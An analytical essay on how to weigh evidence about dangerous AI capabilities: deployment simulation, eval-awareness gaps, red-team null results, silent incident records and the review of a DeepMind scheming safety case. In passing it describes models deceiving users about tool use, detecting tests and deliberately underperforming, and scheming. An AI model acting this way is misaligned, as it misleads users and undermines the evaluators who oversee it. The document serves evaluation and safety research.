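One area where developers can observe the real outcome is how their models behave with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used such observations to check OpenAI's tests. Its method, Deployment Simulation, takes real conversations with an existing model, stripped of identifying details, and removes everything after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic.

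The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and 20 categories of misbehaviour. It compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the standard test in 7 of 13 (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported these percentages without the counts. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard test 16 times.

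Three of the standard test's six misses in the smaller group concerned extremist content. The test had found no unsafe answers on that topic in any of the versions, so it could not detect a change. A test that finds no unsafe answers in any model is useless for comparing them, even if every individual mark is correct.

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict the rate of misbehaviour, which is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. On average, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's,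 although the team had preregistered a prediction that they would be better.

The simulation did look much more like real use. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from every group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. That advantage may shrink when agents use tools, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI warned in December 2026 that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the environment is artificial.

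The same post discusses a more direct comparison by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They tested whether six models respected warnings during long tasks, and compared the results with similar situations in records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). One might have expected models to behave better when they suspected a test.

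The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen varied the instructions, telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right purpose substantially raised success rates and naming the wrong one substantially lowered them.

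Even so, OpenAI reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in production. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, but it underestimated how often they respected warnings in real cases. An evaluator cannot correct the scores by adding a constant, because the gap between test and production varied so much. If a new model scored 50% and its gap fell within the observed range, it might respect warnings in 60% to 87% of real cases. The test could also rank two models with similar scores in the wrong order, because their gaps could differ by as much as 27 points. Infobae notes the study's own caveats that it matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

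A reliable ranking is enough for some decisions. A developer can use it to check whether a new version has become worse, or to argue that a model poses no more risk than an older one that scored higher. But a capability threshold is an absolute level, and a test that only ranks models cannot show whether a model has crossed it.

Both studies measure how often models do something undesirable, not whether they have a dangerous capability. A model could know enough to help with a weapon but never reveal it in a million ordinary conversations, because nobody asked or because it refused. A sample can also miss rare behaviour. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI also ran both checks on its own models. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*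 described a six-week project in which Transluce staff would examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception.

### Estimating a proxy's error rates from past models

The true-positive rate is the share of models with the ability that pass the test, and the false-positive rate is the share of models without it that pass. To estimate them, an evaluator fixes a pass mark, collects past models whose real ability is known from a better source, such as a realistic trial, and counts the passes in each group. The evaluator has to fix the pass mark first, because a mark chosen to separate these particular models best will probably do worse on new ones.

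The 27 comparisons published by Williams and colleagues illustrate the counting, although they concern behaviour rather than ability. Here a "positive" is a prediction that a kind of misbehaviour will become more common in the next model. The misbehaviour became more common in 14 comparisons and less common in 13. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.

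| Method | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 9 of 14, or 64% (39–84%) | 5 of 13, or 38% (18–64%) | 1.7 |
| Deployment Simulation | 9 of 14, or 64% (39–84%) | 2 of 13, or 15% (4–42%) | 4.2 |

The two methods caught the same number of real increases, so the simulation gave better warnings only because it raised fewer false alarms. The likelihood ratios are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 0.8 to 3.7 for the standard test and about 1.1 to 16 for the simulation. A ratio of 0.8 would mean that a predicted increase was slight evidence against a real increase.

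Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 27 cases as independent. The cases come from only three changes of model, and the predictions for each change tended to move together, so the evidence is closer to three observations than to 27. Four of the standard test's five false alarms came from the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, when it predicted an increase in every category except extremism. At the next change, to GPT-5.2, neither method predicted any increases, so both missed the three that occurred.

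Estimates for a dangerous capability would be weaker still, since there may be only a handful of models to count. Suppose five models known to lack the ability all fail a proxy test, so its observed false-positive rate is zero. A test with a true false-positive rate of 45% would also produce no false positives in five independent models about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the evaluator can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 45%. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 such models with no false positives.

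The false-positive rate also depends on which models are counted. Including old models that were too weak to pass anything makes the rate look low, but it reveals little about how often the test wrongly passes a strong model that has most of the skills but lacks one crucial step. Threshold decisions concern these borderline models, and for the most dangerous abilities there may be no safe way to find out which of them have the real ability.

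## Third step: judge how much a null result or a silent record tells

Finding nothing counts against a capability only if somebody would probably have seen it by now if it were real. If the chance of that is 95%, an unsuccessful search is a strong reason to doubt the capability, but if it is 5%, the search should change almost nobody's mind. For a controlled trial, this chance is the study's statistical power. Deployment records usually have no such figure, so the reader has to estimate one from how many people have tried, how much the model helped them and how often anyone would notice.

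### What "not significant" is worth

The likelihood ratio of a null result follows directly from the definition of power:

Likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

The numerator is the chance that a study misses a real effect, and the denominator is the chance that it finds no effect when none exists. Most studies accept a false-positive rate of 5%, so their denominator is 0.95.

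| Power | Likelihood ratio of a null result | Probability of a real effect afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% |
| 36% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

The 36% row corresponds to the laboratory trial's power to detect a doubling of novices' odds. Power is higher for larger effects, so the same null result can be strong evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. A report that a study "found no effect" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect the study could have detected.

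The verdict also throws away much of the data. Take two invented trials, each testing whether a model raises people's success rate by 6 percentage points, and each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) of 3 points. Their power is about 52%, so "not significant" has a likelihood ratio of 0.51 in both. But suppose one trial estimated a gain of 5 points and the other a gain of zero. Neither is significant, because that would take an estimate of about 5.9. If x is the estimate, d the effect in question and s the standard error, and the errors follow a normal curve, the full likelihood ratio is:

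Likelihood ratio = e^((xd − d²/2) / s²)

For the trial that estimated 5 points, this comes to 3.8, which is evidence for the effect even though the result was not significant. For the trial that estimated zero, it is 0.14, which is much stronger evidence against the effect than the verdict alone. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly −1 to 11 points and −6 to 6 points, also show the difference. An author who reports only that a result was not significant leaves out the more useful number.

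Red-teaming raises the same problem, with a series of attempts in place of a single study. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, extends the formula to n independent attempts that all fail:

Likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Here q₁ is the chance that an attempt draws harmful output from a dangerous model, and q₀ is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. With a single trial, they are the power and the false-positive rate. In Kaur's illustrative figures, one failure gives a ratio of 0.11 if the procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, but 0.67 if it succeeds against 90% and 85%. Five failures in a row of the second procedure give 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one failure of the first. So a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a red team's failure informative.

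To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. If the red team can't get the harmful output from that model either, its failure with a new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Even a reported success rate can mislead, because a new model may detect the test and deliberately underperform where the reference model did not. The attempts also have to be independent, so a hundred prompts from one expert, each adapted to the last reply, count as one attempt.

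### Zero successes in a series of trials

Evaluators often report that a model failed every time. A model with a true success rate of p fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 failures and no successes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The approximation works well with more than about 30 trials. For the five models in the previous section's example, it gives 60%, but the exact limit is 45%.

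Doctors have used the rule since at least the 1980s, because rare side effects often don't appear in small trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (*BMJ*, 1995) responded to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but a rate just below that would still be high for a routine procedure.

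A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates how much weaker for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If no prompt produces a harmful response, the likelihood ratio is 0.07 for a harm rate of 1% against 0.5%, and 0.77 for 0.1% against 0.05%. For 0.01% against 0.005%, it is about 0.97, which is practically no evidence. A test suite needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined had 2,100.

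Kaur also argues that when a harm is common, finding no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than finding one. The arithmetic is right. With 520 prompts, we would expect about five harmful outputs at a rate of 1% and between two and three at half that rate, so even one harmful output favours the lower rate. But this comparison only concerns how often the model misbehaves. One genuine harmful output is enough to show that the model is capable of producing it, while failed attempts can't rule that out, however many there are.

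*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turns these ideas into a formal test. An ordinary test assumes there is no effect until the data show one. This test assumes the model succeeds at a rate at or above a safety threshold, p₀, until enough failures make that implausible. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that the capability is absent, and a small study can't provide enough merely by finding nothing.

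If no trial succeeds, it takes 29 trials to conclude, at a 5% error rate, that the true success rate is below 10%, and 299 to conclude that it is below 1%. Someone who tests ten capabilities at once has ten chances of wrongly declaring one absent. Bonferroni's correction, the simplest that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, divides the permitted error rate by ten, which raises the 299 trials to 528 for each capability. They also offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks after each trial whether the evidence is already sufficient either way. When the capability is absent, this version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. They applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

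These figures all assume independent trials, but test designers often write many prompts from the same few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse its near-copies. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same template, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from roughly 0.6% to roughly 2%.

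An upper bound is also not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% bound to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. If one model has no successes in 30 trials and another has two in 100, their upper bounds are about 10% and 6%. An official who treated these bounds as estimates would call the first model more dangerous, though its bound is higher only because the evaluator tested it less. The paper recommends stating what one already knows as a prior probability and working with the whole range of uncertainty.

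More trials cannot fix weak elicitation, because a thousand runs with the wrong tools show only what the model does with those tools. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart require evaluators to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators might manage this against amateurs, especially if they can work with a version that has no safety training or train the model on the dangerous task. They may not match a state with large resources and its own specialists, and they lose most of their advantage once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it.

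Near misses should also lower confidence that a model lacks a capability. The UK's AI Security Institute considers test results a good argument for inability when a system's capabilities are low, but says that confidence in this argument should decrease as results approach the threshold. That seems right, since a small improvement in prompts or tools could carry a model over it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes a related statistical problem. If evaluators estimate danger as the highest level that any test detects, tests that sometimes miss will make the estimate too low, and the size of that error matters most as a model reaches the threshold.

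### The chance of a silent record

A deployment record has no fixed number of trials, but one can still estimate how many cases it should contain if the capability is real:

Expected noticed cases = attempts × added chance of success × chance of detection and attribution

The added chance of success is the part due to the model, after subtracting the attempts that would have succeeded anyway. Detection and attribution means that somebody notices the harm and traces it to an AI model. If cases are rare and independent, the probability of seeing none is:

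P(silence) = e^(−expected noticed cases)

Suppose 20 people try to do something harmful with a model, the model raises each person's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and investigators would notice and correctly attribute half of the extra successes. The expected number of recorded cases is then 20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5, so there is a 61% chance that the record would contain none even though the model helps. With ten times as many attempts, the expected number is 5 and the chance of an empty record is less than 1%.

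If the model doesn't help, the record is almost certain to be silent, so these probabilities are also the likelihood ratios. After the same number of silent months, someone who began by giving the capability a 20% chance should lower that to 13% in the first case and to about 0.2% in the second.

The rule of three also applies when nobody has noticed a case. The expected number of noticed cases is then probably below 3, because if it were 3, the chance of noticing none would be about 5% (e⁻³). With 20 attempts and a 50% chance of detection, this rules out only increases in the chance of success above roughly 30 percentage points. A model could raise a poisoner's chance of success from 5% to 25%, and a record of this size could still show no cases.

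Nobody knows the inputs exactly, and that uncertainty makes a silent record weaker evidence than the average estimate suggests. Suppose that, if the capability is real, the expected number of recorded cases is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. The chance of silence is then the average of 61% and under 1%, or about 31%, whereas using the average expected number, 2.75, would give only 6%. If the capability is real, a silent record also makes the lower figure about 90 times as likely as the higher one. Silence may therefore be stronger evidence of few attempts or poor monitoring than of what the model can do.

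The formula suits harms that almost never happen without AI. Common harms, such as fraud or computer break-ins, happen anyway, so "silence" can only mean that nobody has seen an increase. If there are normally about 100 incidents a year, chance alone moves the total by about 10 in either direction. Investigators would not notice five extra incidents caused by a model unless they could identify them individually.

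### Other reasons for silence

A silent record may mean that AI systems lack the capability, but there are at least seven other possible explanations. Each should leave its own traces, and anyone who relies on one ought to look for them. Otherwise, they could easily explain away any record that doesn't match a prediction, and the prediction would be impossible to refute.

Perhaps very few people have tried. Hardly anyone wants to kill thousands of strangers, so a model might be able to help even if almost nobody has asked it to. In that case, police and court records should show few plots by any method, and the developer's logs should contain few serious requests. Such a silent record is reassuring about harm, at least until someone tries, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model could help.

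New tools can also spread slowly. Criminals have habits and suppliers, and may not change a method that works. If slow adoption explains why there are few cases, surveys and seized devices should show little use of the model among criminals, and cases should become more common as use spreads. This explanation is weaker if criminals have been using the model heavily for a year.

Safeguards may have stopped the attempts. If so, the developer should be able to point to refusals and closed accounts, and the first harm should come from people who got around the safeguards. Models with published weights are a useful comparison because users can remove their safeguards. If such a model is about as capable, has been widely available and still has a silent record, safeguards are a poor explanation for a closed model's silent record.

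Users may lack the skill to turn good advice into results. If so, trials should find that experts gain more than novices, that novices improve with practice, or that the model alone does better than people using it. People disagree about how long this barrier will last. *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a forum discussion, includes the argument that a terrorist can't easily acquire basic laboratory skills such as measuring tiny volumes, which often take months to learn from experienced scientists. One commenter, who learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, calls this "a very thin line of defense" and adds that people with radical beliefs and science degrees are not hard to find. If the commenter is right, a record that is silent because users lack skill could change with a single recruit.

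Secrecy can keep even known cases out of the public record. A spy agency that used a model successfully won't announce it, and a company that lost data may prefer to stay quiet. One sign of this is that court cases, leaks and official disclosures reveal events from a year or more before. If known cases typically took 18 months to become public, it is too early to treat the last 18 months as silent, and an analyst should leave most of the attempts in that period out of the calculation.

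A record may show no harm because nobody was able to detect it. Some organisations did not notice when AI models broke into their systems in 2026. Where detection is poor, outsiders will often find cases before the victims do, and most discoveries will be accidental. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compile medical evidence, tells them to check any report of zero side effects by asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

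How much a silent record tells also depends on how many people report. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report that they have had no burglary with one where only 10% have reported at all. Neither record proves that there were no burglaries, but in the first city they must be rare. AI incident databases are more like the second city, because they depend on people choosing to report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and recommend applying the rule of three to the number of patients in trials instead.

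Finally, developers may have replaced the model before the study appears. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, looked for three faults: testing a model well behind the best available, giving it too little reasoning, too few tools or poor supporting software, and interpreting the results badly. Of the 8,921 papers it could score on all three, 790 (8.9%) had every fault. A null result from such a paper may still be sound for the model it tested. This cause is the easiest to check, because checking requires only the release dates of the tested model and the current one.

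Several of these causes can act at once, and their effects multiply. If three of them each halve the number of noticed cases, the expected number falls from five to about 0.6, and the chance of a silent record rises from under 1% to 54%.

### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

A well-known slogan says that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in a 2009 paper that, taken literally, this is false. His main example was the search for fossils intermediate in form between two species, which would support the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor. Write h for the hypothesis, E for finding such a fossil and not-E for a completed search that finds none. Then:

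P(E | h) > P(E | not-h) if and only if P(not-E | h) < P(not-E | not-h)

This holds because the probabilities of finding and not finding a fossil add up to 1. If finding one would support the hypothesis, then not finding one must count against it, at least a little. Econlib quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point and adding that the evidence may be strong or very weak, depending on how likely the cause is to produce the observation. Sober similarly took the slogan, read charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the record barely counts against a common ancestor.

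In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on Sober's paper, Strevens (2008) accepts the mathematics but takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence, meaning evidence whose strength investigators can agree on. How much an unsuccessful dig counts against an intermediate form depends on how likely the dig was to find its fossil if the form existed. That depends on where the animals lived, how they died and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and experts may reasonably disagree about all of these. They will agree that the unsuccessful dig counts against the form to some degree, but without knowing how much, they can't tell whether the form never existed or nobody has looked hard enough.

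Strevens divides the discovery of an intermediate fossil into three events: the intermediate form existed, a specimen became a fossil, and the expedition found it. If the chances of fossilisation and discovery are the same whether or not the species share an ancestor, they cancel out of the likelihood ratio for a discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the form would have existed with probability 0.9 if the species share an ancestor and 0.3 if they don't. Finding the fossil then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, however hard fossils are to find. Finding nothing has a ratio of (1 − 0.9d)/(1 − 0.3d), where d is the chance that a form that existed leaves a fossil and the expedition finds it. This ratio is 0.99 when d is 1% and 0.26 when d is 90%. So people who disagree about d will disagree about how much finding nothing counts against a shared ancestor, even though they agree about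 how much a discovery supports one.

Arguments about silent deployment records often depend on how many attacks people think investigators would notice. One confirmed attack that depended on a model would persuade nearly everyone. Without one, people who think investigators would notice most attacks draw a very different conclusion from people who think they would notice few, and both may be reasoning correctly.

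Strevens's argument seems the more useful of the two readings because it isolates what the parties disagree about, and part of that can be measured. A security team can stage harmless break-ins and count how many the defenders notice. A developer can have testers pose as malicious users and count how many of their accounts its monitoring catches. If defenders notice 45 of 50 staged intrusions, it is hard to maintain that they would miss most real ones, though skilled attackers may be harder to catch than the testers. The number of real attempts is harder to measure and will probably remain the larger source of disagreement.

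### When silence is strong evidence

Silence is strong evidence against a claim that implies many noticeable cases. Suppose someone claims that a chatbot lets any determined amateur carry out a certain attack, meaning that it raises the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. If 1,000 people have tried and only one success in ten comes to light, there should be at least 20 known cases. The chance of seeing none would be at most about 1 in 500 million, so almost certainly either the claim is false or the estimate of 1,000 attempts is badly wrong. If the claim were instead that the chatbot adds 0.1 percentage points, we would expect only 0.1 known cases, and seeing none would be little evidence against it.

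Silence is also stronger evidence when success is hard to hide or people have a reason to advertise it. It is strongest when many skilled people have used a model without safeguards for long enough that disclosures should have caught up, and someone has measured the rate of detection in that field. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, attempts are few, success might be rare and investigators might not recognise a model's role, so even a decade of silence could be weak evidence that a model cannot help.

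## Combining the evidence and deciding what to do

Once the proxy result and the field result each have a likelihood ratio, combining them takes one line of arithmetic:

Final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the proxy result × likelihood ratio of the field result

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

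In an invented example, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would at least double a novice's odds of completing a dangerous laboratory task. The model passes a proxy test, as do 90% of models with this ability and 30% of models without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds that the model has the ability rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability rises from 20% to 43%.

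Then a realistic trial finds no significant gain. If the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, its null result has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, as the previous section showed. The odds fall to about 0.5 and the probability to 33%. If the chance was about 90%, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability falls to 7%.

After the weak trial, the evaluator should still be more worried than before either result came in (33% against 20%), although people sometimes treat a trial that finds nothing as cancelling an alarming test score. To cancel the score in this example, the trial would need a ratio of 1/3, which takes power of about 68%.

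The answer also depends on the starting probability:

| Starting probability | After the passed test | After the test and the weak null | After the test and the strong null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 43% | 33% | 7% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 23% |

Two people can agree about both studies and still reach very different conclusions because they started with very different probabilities. If an evaluator publishes the ratios, readers can apply them to their own starting probabilities. But the starting probability must not already include the evidence. Someone who is worried because he has read the model's test scores would count those scores twice if he then multiplied by 3.

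### When two results share a flaw

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the results are independent once we know whether the model has the ability. If they aren't, the second ratio has to take the first result into account:

P(second result | ability, first result) / P(second result | no ability, first result)

Suppose the evaluator runs a second proxy test with the same error rates as the first, and the model passes again. Multiplying the odds by 3 a second time would raise the probability from 43% to 69%. But both sets of questions may come from the same published protocols, and models without the ability may pass because they memorised those protocols. A model that passed the first test without the ability would then pass the second too. If models with the ability also pass or fail both tests together, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

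The same thing can happen with null results. Imagine two trials that give novices the same short lesson in using the model. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the lesson is good enough, giving each trial 90% power, or that it isn't, giving each trial 10% power. On average the power is 50%, so one null result has a ratio of 0.53, and multiplying two of them gives 0.28. But if the lesson is poor, both trials will probably miss a real effect. If the model can help, the chance that both find nothing is:

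(0.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 41%

Two independent trials with 50% power would both miss the effect only 25% of the time, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would lower the probability from 43% to 17%. The correct ratio for this pair is 0.45, which lowers it to 25%. A second trial with a different lesson would have been more informative than a repeat of the first.

A proxy test and a trial can share a flaw even when their results conflict. If both use a procedure with good instructions online, the model may pass the test because it saw those instructions in training, and the trial may find no gain from the model because the control group can look them up. Both results would then be likely whether or not the model could help with a poorly documented procedure, so neither should change the evaluator's view of that ability much.

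### Which kind of evidence should count for more

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a post by the pandemic preparedness non-profit SecureBio, ranks evidence in four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are theoretical arguments, tests of the model, uplift studies in real laboratories, and incidents and near misses.

The post accepts that tests have many faults and defends them mainly as the best evidence available for the money. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for an uplift study with enough participants. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of that. The post compares tests to laboratory studies in drug discovery, which are more informative than pure theory and much cheaper than clinical trials.

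SecureBio points out that even the top tier may not be conclusive. The first people to carry out an attack with AI would probably have been almost capable of it already, and investigators would find it hard to prove that the model's help was decisive.

A ranking like this describes the evidence each method can provide at its best, and a particular study may provide much weaker evidence. In the example above, the weak trial belongs to a higher tier than the proxy test, but it divided the odds by only 1.5, while the test multiplied them by 3.

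The right order also depends on the claim. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", in which an AI system makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task. A laboratory trial is the better evidence of real uplift. To show that a model can do something at all, one success at a long and messy real task may be enough. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tasks as a complement to benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology's piece of the same title gives the example of Claude agents that built a compiler able to compile the Linux kernel. That is a sample of one with no control group, so it doesn't show how often agents would succeed or how much they would help a person.

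Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the laboratory trial with 153 novices, is more optimistic about trials, calling them perhaps "first among equals" within a portfolio of evidence. He also disputes that trials cost far more than tests. The trial cost $1.9 million, while he estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Models often beat a new benchmark within months, so someone soon has to pay for another. In his experience, skilled staff are scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. SecureBio's argument still seems right for routine checks, because nobody can run a new eight-week trial for every release.

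Righetti says trials may also understate what a model can do in real use. For instance, 40% of the participants never uploaded an image, though images might have helped with troubleshooting. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Even so, the trial surprised most experts, and several somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk.

The two positions are closer in practice than they seem. Righetti proposes trials about twice a year to validate the benchmarks that developers run on every model. SecureBio wants researchers to look for "correlates of uplift", which are test results that track success in trials, much as antibody levels can predict whether a vaccine protects people. If participants failed at a step because the model gave bad advice, a test question about that step might show whether the next model still makes the mistake. Nobody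 has yet shown that this works well.

Trials that find no uplift also need replacing much sooner than trials that find it. A reader commenting on the SecureBio post argues that if a trial finds uplift from one model, its more capable successors presumably provide it too. A null result can't be extended to later models in the same way.

### What sceptics ask for

Others want evidence much more closely tied to real harm before anyone takes burdensome action. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They examined four red-teaming studies of language models. One did not compare model access with internet access. Two others found no significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not make clear whether it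 was significant.

Peppin and colleagues were right that these studies concerned planning and information, which are only early steps in an attack. But a null result from 45 or 100 people may be weak evidence, and the studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. The review supports the conclusion that nobody has measured the danger well more strongly than the conclusion that there is none. Peppin and colleagues sensibly asked for experiments with proper controls in realistic settings, and the 2025 laboratory trial partly met that request.

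The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the latter a co-author of Peppin's, have since made a broader argument about policy in two essays published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology*, their best-known essay, recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. It does not try to quantify probabilities. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm. Anticipatory restrictions also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and they may gain only a few months, because models with published weights soon catch up with the best closed ones.

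SecureBio responds to demands for stronger evidence by arguing that waiting is also risky, because only an incident or near miss would be close to conclusive, and by then many people might be dead. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution, so the disagreement is largely about how burdensome a precaution the present evidence can justify.

### How cancer researchers classify conflicting evidence

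The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has a written rule for a very similar problem, in which a chemical causes tumours in animals but studies of exposed people are missing or inconclusive. Its experts rate the evidence from humans, from animals and about the mechanism separately, and then combine the three ratings (IARC, 2019).

Animal evidence usually counts as "sufficient" if a chemical causes malignant tumours in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species. Human evidence is "inadequate" if there are no data, or if the studies are too poor, imprecise or inconsistent to support a conclusion either way. When animal evidence is sufficient and human evidence is inadequate, the classification depends on the mechanism:

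| Evidence about the mechanism | Classification |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence of cancer-related effects in exposed people | Group 1, carcinogenic to humans |
| Strong evidence of such effects in human cells or tissues | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate evidence, or strong evidence only in other experimental systems | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Strong evidence that the mechanism behind the animal tumours doesn't operate in humans | Group 3, not classifiable |

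Evidence about mechanism can change how IARC classifies a chemical. IARC evaluated quinoline and styrene-7,8-oxide at the same meeting, and both had sufficient animal evidence and inadequate human evidence. It placed quinoline in Group 2B but styrene-7,8-oxide in Group 2A, because it found strong evidence that styrene-7,8-oxide has three typical properties of carcinogens, compared with one for quinoline.

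The rule prevents a weak human study from cancelling a strong animal result. Human evidence can count as "suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" only if several high-quality studies agree across the full range of exposures people encounter, and their confidence intervals should be narrow. Even then, the finding applies only to the cancers and conditions studied. The laboratory trial of novices would fall well short of a comparable standard because it had little chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Under a similar rule for AI, a model with strong proxy results and no field evidence except that trial would be in the "possible" category.

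Evaluators could use logs of how a model passed a test the way IARC uses evidence of how a substance causes cancer. They could raise the classification if the model solved the problems that stop real novices, and discount the pass if it copied leaked answers. IARC similarly discounts animal tumours caused by a process that humans don't have.

The rule is less clear when there is strong positive evidence in animals and strong negative evidence in humans. IARC's summary table has no row for that combination, so it would fall into Group 3 by default, but the written description of Group 2B could be read as covering it. The experts can also depart from the rule in exceptional cases if they explain why. A version for AI would need an explicit rule for this combination, because larger trials may well produce it.

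IARC classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how dangerous they are. A "probably carcinogenic" substance may therefore be unlikely to cause cancer at a given exposure, and one in Group 3 may be unsafe. Regulators still have to decide what to do about each one.

### Reviewers who declined to give numbers

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows why experts may be reluctant to use likelihood ratios. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. That would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested the model did not have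 both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. The proxy results were reassuring in this case, so the reviewers had to judge how strongly failing a test supports a claim of inability. They asked whether the tasks were a reasonable measure of the ability, whether the model had really performed badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

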